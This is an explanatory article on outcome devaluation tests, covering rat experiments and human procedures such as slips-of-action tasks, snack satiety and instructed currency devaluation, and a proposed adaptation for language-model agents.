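# Telling an agent that an outcome is worthless: instructed and experienced devaluation in people and language models

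## The outcome devaluation test and two ways to make an outcome worthless

Outcome devaluation is a procedure in experimental psychology that tests whether a person or an animal performs an action for the sake of its result. The experimenter lets the subject learn an action that produces some outcome, such as a food pellet, makes that outcome less valuable, and then watches whether the subject keeps performing the action. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported the first such experiment, on rats. Psychologists have since adapted the procedure for people, and Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a version for AI agents.

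The outcome devaluation test exists because purposeful behaviour is hard to recognise from the outside. A hungry rat may press a lever to get a food pellet, or it may press because earlier pellets strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, with no expectation of food involved. In either case the rat presses just as eagerly, and it presses more as training goes on. The two kinds of rat behave differently only when the pellets lose their appeal, since only the rat that presses to get pellets then has a reason to slow down.

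### Training, devaluation and test

Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats with two kinds of food. The rats earned one by pressing a lever and received the other regardless of what they did. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated within every session in the second.

In the next stage of *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) devalued the sucrose pellets the rats had previously pressed for. The rats ate the pellets and were then made ill by an injection of lithium chloride. After several rounds, they ate fewer of the pellets. A control group acquired an aversion to the free food instead. This control matters because both groups had been ill and had acquired an aversion to a food, so they differed only in whether that food was the one the lever had produced.

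The rats then went back to the lever, but pressing it produced nothing. Rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food. In further tests, where pressing earned food again, Adams and Dickinson confirmed that the two aversions were comparably strong, so a weaker aversion did not explain why the control rats had pressed more.

Experimenters leave the food tray empty in the last phase so that the rat can't learn anything new about the outcome during the test. If a spoiled pellet dropped into the tray after each press, the rat could learn then that pressing now brings something nasty, and it would press less even if it had never connected the lever with the pellets before. In a test without feedback (called an extinction test in the literature), a rat that presses less must be combining two things it learned separately: that the lever brings these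 pellets, and that these pellets are now bad.

An experiment by Balleine and colleagues shows how much the feedback can matter. Sixteen thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, for instance pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to obtain a sugar solution. Eight rats received the lithium injection straight after a session with the sugar. The other eight received it six hours later, a delay that leaves the sugar's value intact. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats with the immediate injection performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often. When the experimenters later let the sequence produce sugar again, the two groups performed equally at first, and then the rats with the immediate injection quickly reduced both actions. Someone who ran only that later session would have concluded that the first action also depended on the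 sugar's value from the outset.

However, responding declines when the outcome is withheld, so the gap between responding for a devalued outcome and responding for a valued one tends to shrink as the test goes on. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that a researcher can therefore unintentionally bias the result by choosing how many minutes of the test to analyse.

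Experimenters can devalue a food through illness or by letting the animal eat its fill. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* describes a satiety procedure for rats that have learned two actions, each for a different food. A rat gets free access to 15 grams of either grain or sucrose pellets for an hour. It then spends ten minutes in the test chamber, where both actions are available but neither produces food. A rat that acts for the outcome should neglect the action that earned the food it has just eaten. Before a second test, the experimenters devalue the other food, which should reverse the rat's preference.

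After the test, each rat has ten minutes with ten grams of each food, and the experimenters measure how much of each it eats. This is a manipulation check, a separate measure of whether the devaluation lowered the outcome's value for that subject. Without it, the experimenters couldn't tell whether a rat presses regardless of the pellets' value or because it still likes them.

Satiety also complicates the test, because a full animal may work less for any food. The mouse experiments in *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism* control for this by feeding the animals in both conditions. For an hour, a mouse can eat as much as it wants of the pellets it had pressed a lever for on one day, and of its ordinary grain on the other. After each meal, it spends five minutes with the lever, which delivers no pellets. Both meals fill the mouse, but only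 the pellet meal lowers the value of the pellets.

### Goal-directed actions and habits

A drop in pressing is informative because it depends on two conditions, which De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. The agent must know which action brings which outcome, and it must be able to judge that outcome by its current needs and desires and use the judgement in deciding whether to act. A rat that has never learned that the lever brings pellets has no reason to stop pressing when the pellets lose their value. Knowing where the pellets come from isn't enough either, because the rat might still press without being influenced by their present value.

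An action that meets both conditions is goal-directed, meaning that the agent chooses it because of the outcome it expects and what that outcome is worth to it now. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, state this requirement in philosophical terms. They argue that nobody should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires without experimental evidence that the action rests on a belief about what it causes and a desire for that result, and that the two combine rationally. They wanted a strict standard because people are tempted to attribute purposes even to sunflowers turning towards the light.

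A habit, by contrast, is an action that a cue triggers regardless of the outcome's current value, because reward or repetition has linked the cue to the action. The cue can be a light, a tone, or the chamber where the animal learned to press a lever. De Wit and colleagues recount that rats' lever pressing is goal-directed after moderate training, but after very long training the rats keep pressing for food they no longer want.

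Researchers usually read that persistence as the mark of a habit, but an action can also persist for other reasons. Watson and colleagues note that the subject may be confused, may never have learned which action earned which outcome, or may be trying out its options after noticing that no action earns anything any more. A small experiment may also miss a real drop. Heyes and Dickinson add that the experimenter may have altered the wrong thing. In their example, a researcher switches rats from hunger to thirst, expecting this to change their desire for a sugar solution, and sees no change in the action that leads to it. The researcher might wrongly conclude that desire plays no part in the action. The switch does change what rats do, provided they have previously consumed the sugar solution and the food pellets while thirsty.

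A drop in responding after devaluation, in a test without feedback and against a proper control, is good evidence that a rat knows what outcome its action brings and cares what that outcome is worth. Continued responding suggests a habit, but this evidence is weaker and needs support from a manipulation check and a test of what the subject knows.

In an experiment that Dickinson described in 1985, rats pressed less after devaluation but did not stop. The lecture notes *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Action* present this as a puzzle, because devaluation should not affect a habit and should eliminate goal-directed pressing. The notes resolve it by applying "habitual" and "goal-directed" to the processes behind an action, both of which can drive the same action at once. Studies of people often allow for this by subtracting the number of responses for the devalued outcome from the number for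 the outcome that is still valuable. A large difference indicates strong control by the outcome's value, and a difference near zero indicates little or none.

### Devaluing by experience and devaluing by telling

Both ways of devaluing a rat's food depend on the rat's own contact with it, so they are forms of experienced devaluation. The term also covers rewards that stop paying out. Experimenters can do much the same with people, and de Wit and colleagues mention studies that sated participants on snacks, or smokers on cigarettes. In instructed devaluation, the experimenter instead tells participants that one of the outcomes is no longer worth having, for example that a currency they have been earning has lost its value. This method requires language, so it can't be used with rats.

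Telling a participant that an outcome is worthless serves the same purpose in the test as feeding them until they no longer want it, but the two methods change different things. Someone who has eaten three bags of crisps will enjoy the next crisp less, though they may still believe everything they believed before about what crisps are, what they cost and which button delivers them. A participant who is told "this coin now costs you money" has had no unpleasant experience with the coin, which looks the same on the screen, but their belief about what happens when they get it has changed.

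The two methods also tend to involve different kinds of outcome. Food is rewarding in itself to a hungry animal. Coins and points in a computer task are secondary rewards, which are worth having only for what they lead to, and participants often know what that is only because the experimenter told them. The experimenter can therefore devalue a coin by telling participants that it is now worthless. This makes instructed devaluation convenient, but it also means that the coin's value may have depended on what the experimenter said from the start.

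A participant who is told that a coin is now worthless can usually also work out what the experimenter would like to see next. Devaluing crisps by giving the participant a meal of them provides no such hint, or at least a much weaker one.

### Agents built on language models

An experimenter can tell a language model, as well as a person, that an outcome is worthless. A language model is a computer program that learns to predict the next word across a vast body of published text. People then use it for conversation or to carry out tasks. Schulz and Scheuber call a machine an agent when it acts over many steps and the outcomes of its earlier actions affect what it receives later. A language model becomes an agent when its developers connect it to software tools, so that it can run code or search the web and then process the results.

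A language model's response depends on its weights, its context, and some chance in the choice of each word. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training has fixed. The context is the text the model is currently given, which may include instructions, a conversation, or a running record of its own actions and their results. The prompt is the part of the context that a developer or user writes to set the model a task. A new conversation starts with the same weights and an empty context. The model therefore keeps what training put into the weights but loses any behavior that depended only on the earlier text, unless the system has saved notes that it loads at the start.

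Developers can change a language model's weights by training it further, either on examples of the behaviour they want or with rewards. In reward training, the model's own outputs are scored, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This can also be done over long sequences of actions, with the score depending on how the whole episode turned out. Schulz and Scheuber regard this as the setting closest to an animal experiment, because the agent's history then consists of the consequences of its actions.

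An agent can come to pursue an outcome through instruction or through training. Suppose an agent chooses between two buttons, one of which produces blue tokens. It may press that button because its prompt includes the instruction "collect as many blue tokens as you can", in which case the goal is a line of text and lasts only until the conversation ends. Or its prompt may not mention tokens, and it may press the button because thousands of rounds of reward training have left it with a tendency to do so. An observer who watches only the button presses may see no difference between the two cases.

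Schulz and Scheuber suggest two ways to devalue the outcome for an agent that has learned from rewards. The experimenter can set the reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The first method is closer to experienced devaluation, but it differs from satiety because a training reward changes the model and isn't something the model can consume to excess. The second is nearly the same as the instructed devaluation psychologists use with people.

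For the agent with the goal in its prompt, however, the announcement appears in the same place as the goal. The agent reads an instruction to collect blue tokens and, later in the same text, a statement that they are worth nothing. For the agent with the trained tendency, the announcement doesn't change the weights and can affect behaviour only while it remains in the context. Schulz and Scheuber point out, about a different animal experiment, that a rat has read no description of the behaviour it shows. In both of our cases the language model very probably has, because its training text is full of people who hear that something has become worthless and stop pursuing it.

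When a rat stops pressing for a food that has made it ill, the natural conclusion is that it had been pressing to get the food. An agent that stops pressing for blue tokens after an experimenter says they are worthless may likewise have been pursuing the tokens. But it may instead have taken the announcement as a new instruction and followed it, as it would have followed almost any other. The experimenter can't tell which explanation is right just from seeing the agent stop.

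## Lowering an outcome's value in people: instruction, satiety, bad taste and disconnected electrodes

A person who stops working for an outcome after hearing that it is worthless may just be following instructions. How likely that is depends on what the experimenter does to the outcome and says at the time. Participants may hear that an outcome has lost its value, eat it until they want no more, taste a spoiled version of it, or watch someone disconnect the device that delivers it.

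### The slips-of-action test

The slips-of-action test is the most common task for instructed devaluation, according to de Wit and colleagues. A slip of action is a response that a familiar cue triggers even though the person no longer wants its result. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome‑revaluation task* (Watson, Gladwin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who sets off for a new office but turns towards the old one at a crossroads.

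*Impaired Formation and Expression of Goal-Directed and Habitual Control in Parkinson’s Disease* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a version with pictures of fruit. In the training phase, a computer screen shows a closed box with a fruit on the front as the cue, and the participant has two seconds to press a left or a right key. The correct key opens the box, shows another fruit inside and earns points, while the wrong key opens an empty box. An apple on the front might mean that the left key earns a watermelon, and grapes that the right key earns cherries. A correct press within one second earns three points, and slower ones earn two or one. Over 72 trials, participants learn by trial and error which key to press for each of six cues and what each box contains.

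In most versions, the fruit on the front differs from the fruit inside, and no fruit plays both roles. Mi and colleagues added pairs in which the two are the same, and pairs in which a fruit is the cue for one key and the outcome of the other. A coconut on the front might be the cue for the right-hand key, while the left-hand key earns a coconut inside. With this last kind of pair, thinking about outcomes brings the wrong key to mind, so participants do better if they link the cue directly to the key.

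After training, the experimenter devalues two of the six outcome fruits at the start of each test block. The screen shows all six for five seconds, with a cross through the two that now lose participants points. Closed boxes then appear one at a time, for two seconds each. Participants should press the correct key if the box contains a fruit that still earns points, and press nothing if it contains a crossed-out one.

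If the watermelon has a cross, a participant who sees the apple box has to recall that it contains a watermelon, remember that watermelons now lose points, and refrain from pressing. Someone who has learned only "apple, left key" will press. The short display is meant to make such slips more likely, since it leaves little time to override a practised response. The crosses also move between blocks, so that each fruit loses its value in two of the six and participants can't rely on a fixed list of boxes to ignore.

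The boxes stay closed throughout the test and no points appear, so participants get no feedback. Unlike rats tested with an empty food tray, they know that the computer is still counting their points and will show them the total at the end. De Wit and colleagues note that this allows many more test trials than an ordinary test in which outcomes stop.

### Scoring the test

Mi and colleagues used a version with six blocks of 24 trials, and each of the six cues appears four times in a block. Two of the six outcomes are devalued in each block, so 8 of its trials offer a devalued outcome and 16 offer a valued one. The whole test has 144 trials, 48 devalued and 96 valued.

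The following numbers are invented. A participant, Anna, presses a key on 84 of the 96 valued trials and on 12 of the 48 devalued trials:

- response rate for valued outcomes: 84 / 96 = 87.5%
- response rate for devalued outcomes: 12 / 48 = 25%
- difference score: 87.5 − 25 = 62.5 percentage points

Dietrich, de Wit and Horstmann (2016), in *General Habit Propensity Relates to the Sensation Seeking Subdomain of Impulsivity*, call this difference the devaluation sensitivity index. A score of 100 would mean that Anna pressed for every valued outcome and no devalued one.

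The difference score understates sensitivity to value in people who press less overall. A second invented participant, Ben, is slow and often misses the two-second limit. He presses on 48 valued trials (50%) and 6 devalued ones (12.5%), for a score of 37.5. Ben looks much less sensitive than Anna, yet both press about a quarter as often for a devalued outcome as for a valued one. Mi and colleagues therefore also divide the difference by the response rate for valued outcomes. Anna then scores 62.5 / 87.5 = 0.71 and Ben 37.5 / 50 = 0.75.

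In *Tryptophan Depletion Promotes Habitual over Goal-Directed Control of Appetitive Responding in Humans*, Worbe, Savulich and colleagues (2015) gave the 144-trial test to 18 healthy volunteers who had received a placebo drink. They pressed on about 81% of valued trials and 35% of devalued ones, a difference of 46 points. Healthy people make many slips in this test, so a devalued response rate well above zero is not by itself a sign that something is wrong.

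### Checking what participants know and whether they can hold back

Anna's 12 presses for devalued fruit could be habitual, but she might also have forgotten what was in the boxes, or have trouble withholding any key press at short notice. Researchers add separate tests for these possibilities.

Before the slips-of-action test, Worbe and colleagues tested whether participants knew which key earned which fruit. On each of 36 trials, participants saw two open boxes, one containing a fruit that the left key had earned and the other a fruit that the right key had earned. One fruit was crossed out, and participants had to press the key that had earned the other. The cues from training did not appear, so no familiar picture could trigger a practised response. A crossed-out fruit earned participants nothing in this test, whereas in the later one it lost them points. The placebo group chose correctly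 on 94% of trials.

That is good evidence that they knew which key earned which fruit. But the slips-of-action test also requires them to know which fruit each *cue* stands for, and someone could know that the left key earns watermelons without remembering that the apple box contains a watermelon. Dietrich and colleagues therefore also used a paper questionnaire with separate questions about cue and key, cue and outcome, and key and outcome.

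To test whether participants have trouble withholding a press, the experimenter runs another set of blocks in which the crosses cover two of the six *cues*. If the apple has a cross, the participant should not press when the apple box appears. Participants still have to remember two crossed-out pictures, respond quickly and withhold some presses, but they no longer need to think about what is in the box. Worbe and colleagues reason that poor memory for the crosses or general difficulty with stopping should affect both tests equally.

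Suppose Anna again presses on 84 of 96 valued trials in these control blocks, but on only 6 of the 48 trials with a crossed-out cue. Her difference score is then 75, compared with 62.5 in the main test, and her extra slips in the main test seem to come from having to take the outcome into account. If she had pressed on 12 crossed-out trials in both tests, it would be more likely that she struggles to stop herself or loses track of the crosses.

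The main test is harder than the other, though, because it also requires recall under time pressure. A person who remembers the boxes correctly but slowly would do worse on it without having stronger habits.

### The symmetrical version

Watson and colleagues identify a more basic problem with the training. Every fruit earns points during training, so a participant can get full points by learning which key goes with which cue and ignoring the fruit inside. Worbe and colleagues told participants to attend to the fruit, but the scoring did not reward doing so. Someone who ignored that instruction would press for devalued fruit in the test because they never learned where it was, and would appear to have a strong habit.

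Their symmetrical outcome-revaluation task makes the outcomes matter from the start. The participant plays a skateboarder who collects four kinds of ice cream from four vans and four scooters, each with its own logo. Before each block, a screen shows which two ice creams earn a point and which two lose one. Participants must then pick out the two valuable ones from memory, and they see the screen again if they make a mistake. When a vehicle appears, they have 600 milliseconds to press the space bar. Its ice cream comes into view only afterwards, so they have to decide from the vehicle alone.

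Vans and scooters appear in separate training blocks. Cornettos and Rockets might always be valuable in van blocks, and Magnums and soft-serve cones in scooter blocks. Each ice cream is worth collecting half the time, but each vehicle always calls for the same response. For example, participants should always press for the van with Cornettos and never for the scooter with Cornettos. So they have to think about the ice creams at first, but over 512 trials they can also form a direct link between vehicle and response.

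The test mixes vans and scooters in the same block, hides the ice creams behind an advertising board and gives no feedback. Suppose Cornettos and Rockets are valuable in a given block. Participants should still press for the Cornetto van and let the Magnum van pass, as in training. But they should now press for the Cornetto scooter, which they always let pass in training, and not for the Magnum scooter, which they always pressed for. Watson and colleagues call the Cornetto scooter's ice cream "upvalued" and the Magnum scooter's "devalued".

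This allows a fairer comparison than the original test, which compares trials that require a press with trials that require none. In that test, someone who responds slowly looks good at holding back, because a late press counts as correct restraint on a devalued trial and as an error on a valued one. In the symmetrical task, researchers can compare the Magnum scooter with the Magnum van, which both require restraint. Fatigue, boredom or general slowness should affect both equally, but only the scooter requires participants to suppress a trained press. Researchers make a similar comparison between the two vehicles that require a press.

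In the first experiment, 28 participants made more errors on trials where the correct response had changed since training. Afterwards, they remembered almost perfectly which vehicle carried which ice cream. Another 39 participants showed the same pattern after a week of training. When asked at the end of each test block which ice creams had been valuable, they were right 98% of the time. Forgetting is therefore unlikely to explain the errors, although participants did not have to answer the memory questions within 600 milliseconds.

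Watson and colleagues also excluded anyone who pressed on fewer than a quarter of the upvalued trials, which removed eight of the original 36 participants in the first experiment. The rule was meant to exclude people who weren't attempting the task properly, but it may also have removed some whose trained responses were especially strong.

### A single sentence about money

Outcomes can be devalued by instruction without crosses or rapid trials. De Wit and colleagues told participants who had been earning fictitious coins that a stock market crash had made some currencies worthless, though they still followed this with a version of the slips-of-action test. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, used a simpler procedure. Participants pressed one key to earn diamonds and another to earn gold bars, at whatever speed they liked. An abstract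 image showed which was available, and each diamond or gold bar added the same amount to a payment of up to €15.

After training, a message in Spanish announced a crisis and warned that "from now on, acquiring GOLD will REDUCE your MONEY". Participants then rated how pleasant they found gold and diamonds on a scale from −5 to 5, and the task restarted without delivering either.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues use the ratings as a manipulation check, chiefly to measure whether each person understood the message. This makes sense when an outcome's value depends on a rule, because a person who still rates gold as highly as before has probably misread or missed the message.

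The message also gives the new value of gold without mentioning the keys, so participants have to work out for themselves what to do. In the slips-of-action test, by contrast, participants are usually told both the new value and how to respond to it. In *Stimulus Control Over Action for Food in Obese versus Healthy-weight Individuals*, for example, the experimenters told participants not to respond for foods with a red cross. Participants could follow that instruction without caring about the points, provided they remembered which cue went with which food.

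### Eating one of two snacks until sated

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues adapted their task from one with real snacks. De Wit and colleagues describe that earlier task in enough detail to repeat it. Participants arrive after six hours without food. One image signals that a button can earn M&Ms, and another signals that a different button can earn Fritos, a salty corn snack. A reward becomes available every ten seconds on average, and the next press collects it. The screen shows a picture of each snack earned. After each day's session, participants receive a third of their winnings to eat.

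To devalue one snack, the experimenter presents a bowl of it as a bonus and asks the participant to eat until it is no longer pleasant. When the participant stops, the experimenter asks whether they would eat more, and refills the bowl until they say no. A three-minute test follows, with both images but no rewards. Participants rate their hunger and how much they want each snack at the start and end of the experiment.

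In a Dutch version with M&Ms and popcorn, the experimenter left participants alone with 160 grams of one snack for ten minutes, then came back to ask whether they wanted more.

The satiety procedure still includes verbal hints, even though the experimenter never has to say that the food is worth less. De Wit and colleagues told participants at the start of each day that they didn't have to keep pressing if they wanted no more of the snacks. A sated participant who remembered this would know that the experimenter considered it sensible to stop pressing.

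Vázquez-Millán and colleagues list several reasons why the procedure may fail to devalue the snack. Participants know they won't have to eat what they earn in the test, so even someone who is full may not mind earning another packet of M&Ms. They may want to take it home, or think that a larger total counts as doing well. Some may stop eating early because they feel watched or want to finish the experiment. De Wit and colleagues found that participants ate 40 grams on average, but one ate about 2 grams and another 144.

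### Making a snack taste bad

Experimenters can also spoil the food. In *Intact corticostriatal control of goal-directed action in Alcohol Use Disorder*, van Timmeren, Quail and colleagues (2020) had participants get snacks from a virtual vending machine by tilting it left or right. Each direction released a different snack after five to ten presses. The snacks piled up on a real plate, and participants expected to eat them at the end. Training continued until participants correctly identified which side released which snack six times in a row.

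The experimenters first tried to devalue one snack by showing participants a video of it infested with waxworms. After testing five healthy volunteers, they concluded that the video wasn't working. From then on, participants also tasted both snacks, one of which contained a bitter solution of magnesium sulfate. They tasted the bitter snack last so that it couldn't spoil the taste of the other one. Participants then watched two minutes of the waxworm video and returned to the vending machine, which they could tilt either way but delivered nothing. Afterwards they rated both snacks.

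Five people are too few to show that such a video can't work in general. But the video looks like a strong manipulation, and without checking, the experimenters would not have known that it failed. It may have failed because participants could see that the worms were in the film and not in the snacks on their plates. The bitter taste is harder to dismiss this way, though someone might still suppose that only the sample had been spoiled.

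### Disconnecting a shock electrode

The outcome can also be something the participant wants to avoid. In another experiment by de Wit and colleagues, participants wore electrodes on both wrists, and the experimenter adjusted the shocks until each person found them unpleasant but not painful. A white rectangle on the left of the screen signalled a shock to the left wrist, which the participant could cancel by pressing a left foot pedal within 750 milliseconds. The right side worked the same way, and a rectangle in the middle meant no shock was coming.

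The experimenter then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist from the machine. Participants were told that this wrist would receive no more shocks and that their only task was to avoid shocks to the other. Nine test trials followed, three for each position of the rectangle. Neither wrist received any shocks during these trials, but participants didn't know this in advance.

This procedure combines instruction with a physical change. The loose wire gives participants a reason, beyond trust, to believe the experimenter. Even so, participants afterwards rated their certainty that the rectangle no longer meant a shock at about 85 out of 100 on average. Some of the remaining pedal presses may therefore have been sensible caution.

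It is also debatable whether anything has lost value in the way a snack does. The participant dislikes shocks as much as before, but cancelling them has lost its value because there are none left to cancel.

The layout was also a weakness because participants could ignore one side of the screen. In a second experiment, participants heard unpleasant noises through earphones and saw an abstract image for each ear in the centre of the screen. The experimenter removed one earpiece and told participants that the image linked to that ear would no longer lead to a noise. Putting the images in the centre solved the layout problem, but participants now knew from the instruction exactly which image they could disregard.

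### How the procedures compare

| Procedure | What a further response would bring | How long the change lasts | What loses value | How the participant learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing out pictures | A loss of points | One block | Only the crossed-out outcomes | A screen, with instructions on when to press |
| Sentence about money | A loss of money | The rest of the task | Only gold | A message that doesn't mention the keys |
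| Satiety | Food they don't want now | Until appetite returns | One snack, and partly the other | Eating |
| Bitter taste and video | Food they expect to be disgusting | As long as they expect it to be bad | The spoiled snack | Tasting and watching |
| Disconnected electrode | Nothing | The rest of the task | Protection of one wrist | The experimenter's words and the loose wire |

A continued response is easier to interpret when the outcome has become harmful than when it has become merely neutral. A participant who presses the pedal for a disconnected wrist wastes a little effort, and might do so out of caution or boredom. A participant who keeps earning gold believes that each bar costs money, so boredom is a weaker explanation and the response is more likely to be a slip or a misunderstanding. Satiety is closer to the neutral case, because participants can leave the food uneaten.

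A temporary drop in value may not make an outcome worthless if participants can keep what they earn. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* gives the example of smokers who have just had a cigarette but know that the craving will return, so working for more cigarettes may still be worthwhile. The slips-of-action test avoids this problem. Its crosses last only a few minutes, but participants can't save a watermelon earned in one block for a later block in which it has value again.

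Instruction is also more precise than satiety. The experimenter can make gold costly without affecting diamonds, but a person full of M&Ms is likely to want fewer Fritos too. This narrows the gap between the response rates for the two snacks, which can make a goal-directed person look habitual.

Experienced devaluation leaves participants more to work out. A sated participant has to notice that they no longer want M&Ms, recall which button earns them, and conclude that there is no point in pressing it. The sentence about gold gives participants the new value and leaves them to work out the rest. The crossed-out pictures come with a rule about when to press, and the participants with the earphones heard which image had become safe. De Wit and colleagues suggest that satiety may prompt fewer conscious attempts to adjust because it is more gradual and less explicit. Finding out whether instructed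 and sated participants do behave differently requires experiments that compare them.

### Where the original goal came from

In the points tasks, instructions also gave the outcome the value that the experimenter later removed. Dietrich and colleagues promised one euro cent per point, and Watson and colleagues promised a pair of cinema tickets for the highest score. The symmetrical task relies on instruction most, since participants receive a new list of valuable ice creams before every block of training. By the test, they have had 32 rounds of practice at changing their goals when told to.

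The points still get their value from a wish that the experimenter didn't create, since most participants wanted money or cinema tickets before they arrived. An announcement that gold now costs money changes only how they can get what they want. A participant who stops earning gold for this reason is acting in a goal-directed way, and the goal is the money. But another participant might press and stop pressing only because the experimenter asked, without caring about the money, and their key presses could look exactly the same.

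When the outcomes are snacks or shocks, the experimenter relies much less on telling participants what to want, but the instructions still explain how the buttons and pedals work and encourage participants to use them.

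## Why told and sated participants give different results

The best comparison between told and sated participants comes from a dispute about habits. Rats that press a lever for long enough keep pressing after they stop wanting the food, and researchers have tried to produce the same change in people by training some for longer than others. Most attempts have failed. Some researchers think the participants formed habits within a day, so further training made no difference, while others think many participants still wanted the snacks.

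### One day of training or three

The first success came from Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*. They ran the task with M&Ms and Fritos on 32 people in a brain scanner. Half did two eight-minute training sessions on one day, while the other half did four sessions a day for three days, six times as much training. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until sated and went back into the scanner for the test.

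The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, while the three-day group pressed for it about as much as for the other snack. The difference was statistically significant with or without one participant whose scores were extreme. The meal had lowered both groups' pleasantness ratings of the eaten snack by a similar amount, so Tricomi and colleagues concluded that longer training had made the pressing habitual.

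De Wit and colleagues tried to produce a training effect of this kind in five experiments between 2011 and 2016. Longer training did not make participants less sensitive to devaluation in any of them. Based on the size of the original effect, they calculated that 16 people in total would be enough to detect it, but they recruited at least 24 per group. Two experiments repeated the snack task outside the scanner, and the other three used wrist shocks, unpleasant noises and the slips-of-action test. Across the series, outcomes were devalued by satiety, by instruction or by disconnecting equipment. In the shock experiment, one group had six training trials and the other had 99.

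In a later, larger attempt with snacks, *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*, Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022) analysed data from 306 people whom four laboratories had tested in five samples. In every sample, participants cut back more on the snack they had eaten than on the other one, but the groups trained for three days did so about as much as those trained for one. When Pool and colleagues added data from the earlier snack experiments, for a total of 402 people, the average adjustment was 0.54 standardised units after the shorter training and 0.41 after the longer. Habit theory predicts a difference in this direction, but this one could easily have arisen by chance.

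None of the repetitions had used a working scanner, although participants in one of the five samples had lain on their backs and listened to recorded scanner noise. Gera, Bar Or and colleagues (2023) suspected that the stress, noise or strangeness of a real scanner might help habits form. In *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain at the individual and group levels*, they repeated the experiment in a real scanner with 123 people and again found no effect of longer training.

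### Participants who hardly adjusted

The averages in these studies hid large differences between people. Pool and colleagues gave each participant a score for how much more they had cut back on the devalued snack than on the valued one. The score compares presses per second at the end of training with presses per second in the test:

score = (change in pressing for the valued snack) − (change in pressing for the devalued snack)

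In an invented example, Clara presses twice a second for each snack at the end of training. In the test, she presses 1.8 times a second for the valued snack and 0.8 times for the devalued one. The changes are −0.2 and −1.2, so her score is −0.2 − (−1.2) = 1.0. If she had slowed to 1.8 for both snacks, her score would be 0, which Pool and colleagues interpret as a sign of habit.

They then used a statistical method that looks for separate groups within a spread of scores. The best fit had two groups, one of 94 participants who had clearly adjusted and one of 212, just over two thirds, who had adjusted little or not at all. The proportion who hardly adjusted was similar after one day of training (101 of 149) and after three (111 of 157).

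Pool and colleagues suggested that the task may create habits too quickly. If most people already press out of habit after one day, two more days can't make much measurable difference. They had reason to expect fast habits because rewards in the snack task become available at unpredictable intervals, so pressing faster earns little more. Rodents form habits sooner under such a schedule than when rewards depend on the number of presses.

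An exploratory analysis seemed to support them. Among the 199 participants who completed questionnaires, those with little anxiety and worry adjusted less after longer training, as expected from the original study. Those with more anxiety and worry hardly adjusted even after one day of training.

But Pool and colleagues also raised doubts about their own test. Participants may have realised that nobody could make them eat the snacks they earned. Pressing a key takes almost no effort, so participants with no appetite for M&Ms may not have cared whether they earned more. Pool and colleagues proposed adding a cost to each press, to give people a reason to stop once they no longer wanted the outcome.

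### Telling participants that gold costs money

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues designed their experiment with gold bars and diamonds to settle this question. They adapted Pool's computer code and kept the same unpredictable intervals, averaging ten seconds, but replaced the snacks with money and used a message instead of a meal to devalue the outcome. They expected participants to have far less reason to keep earning an outcome that cost them money than a snack they could leave uneaten. But if the training itself had created strong habits, most participants should still have kept earning the devalued outcome.

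Before the message appeared, the 123 undergraduates who completed the experiment had to show which image went with gold and which with diamonds. The researchers excluded the 16 who got this wrong. That left 107 participants, of whom 55 had trained for one day (two blocks of trials) and 52 for three days (twelve blocks). They all then read the message about gold, rated both outcomes and took the test without feedback.

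After the message, responses for gold fell sharply in both the group trained for one day and the group trained for three, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much of the variation in the change in pressing is due to the devaluation, after setting aside the variation due to other factors in the analysis. It was 0.71 in this experiment and ranged from 0.09 to 0.45 in Pool's five samples of sated participants.

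Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had predicted that the scores would form a single, goal-directed group, but the same statistical method again found two groups. This time the proportions were roughly reversed, with 71 participants adjusting strongly and 36 adjusting less.

Even the 36 were not much like Pool's 212. Most scored above zero, and their average was close to that of people whom earlier studies had classed as sensitive to the outcome's value. The method sorts people relative to others in the same experiment, so someone can fall into the lower group while still adjusting a good deal. The headcounts therefore understate the difference between the told and sated samples.

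Some of the 36 had stopped pressing for gold completely. Suppose David, another invented participant, presses only 0.2 times a second for each outcome during training. In the test he keeps up that rate for diamonds and never presses for gold. His score is 0 − (−0.2) = 0.2, much lower than Clara's 1.0, although she still pressed for the devalued outcome and he did not. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found real participants like David, who were placed in the supposedly insensitive group only because they had pressed so little during training.

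Longer training also seemed to have the opposite effect to the one the theory of fast habits predicts. After one day of training, 31 of 55 participants were in the group that adjusted strongly, compared with 40 of 52 after three days. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest that the extra practice made participants more familiar with the task and therefore less likely to misunderstand the message. The difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.041), so it is weak evidence that more training improves adjustment. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that one day had already turned most people's pressing into a habit that a change in value couldn't affect.

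### Checking each participant

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also measured how well the devaluation had worked for each participant in the 2026 experiment, by subtracting the participant's pleasantness rating of gold from their rating of diamonds. The larger this gap, the more the participant tended to cut back on gold, with a rank correlation of 0.32 (1 would mean that the two measures ranked participants identically, and 0 that the rankings were unrelated). The 36 who adjusted less also rated gold as more pleasant than the other 71 did, although they still preferred diamonds.

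Participants gave these ratings before the test, so their pressing in the test can't have influenced the ratings. Some people had probably misunderstood the message. Someone who thinks gold is still worth money has a reason to keep earning it, and in the test this looks the same as a habit.

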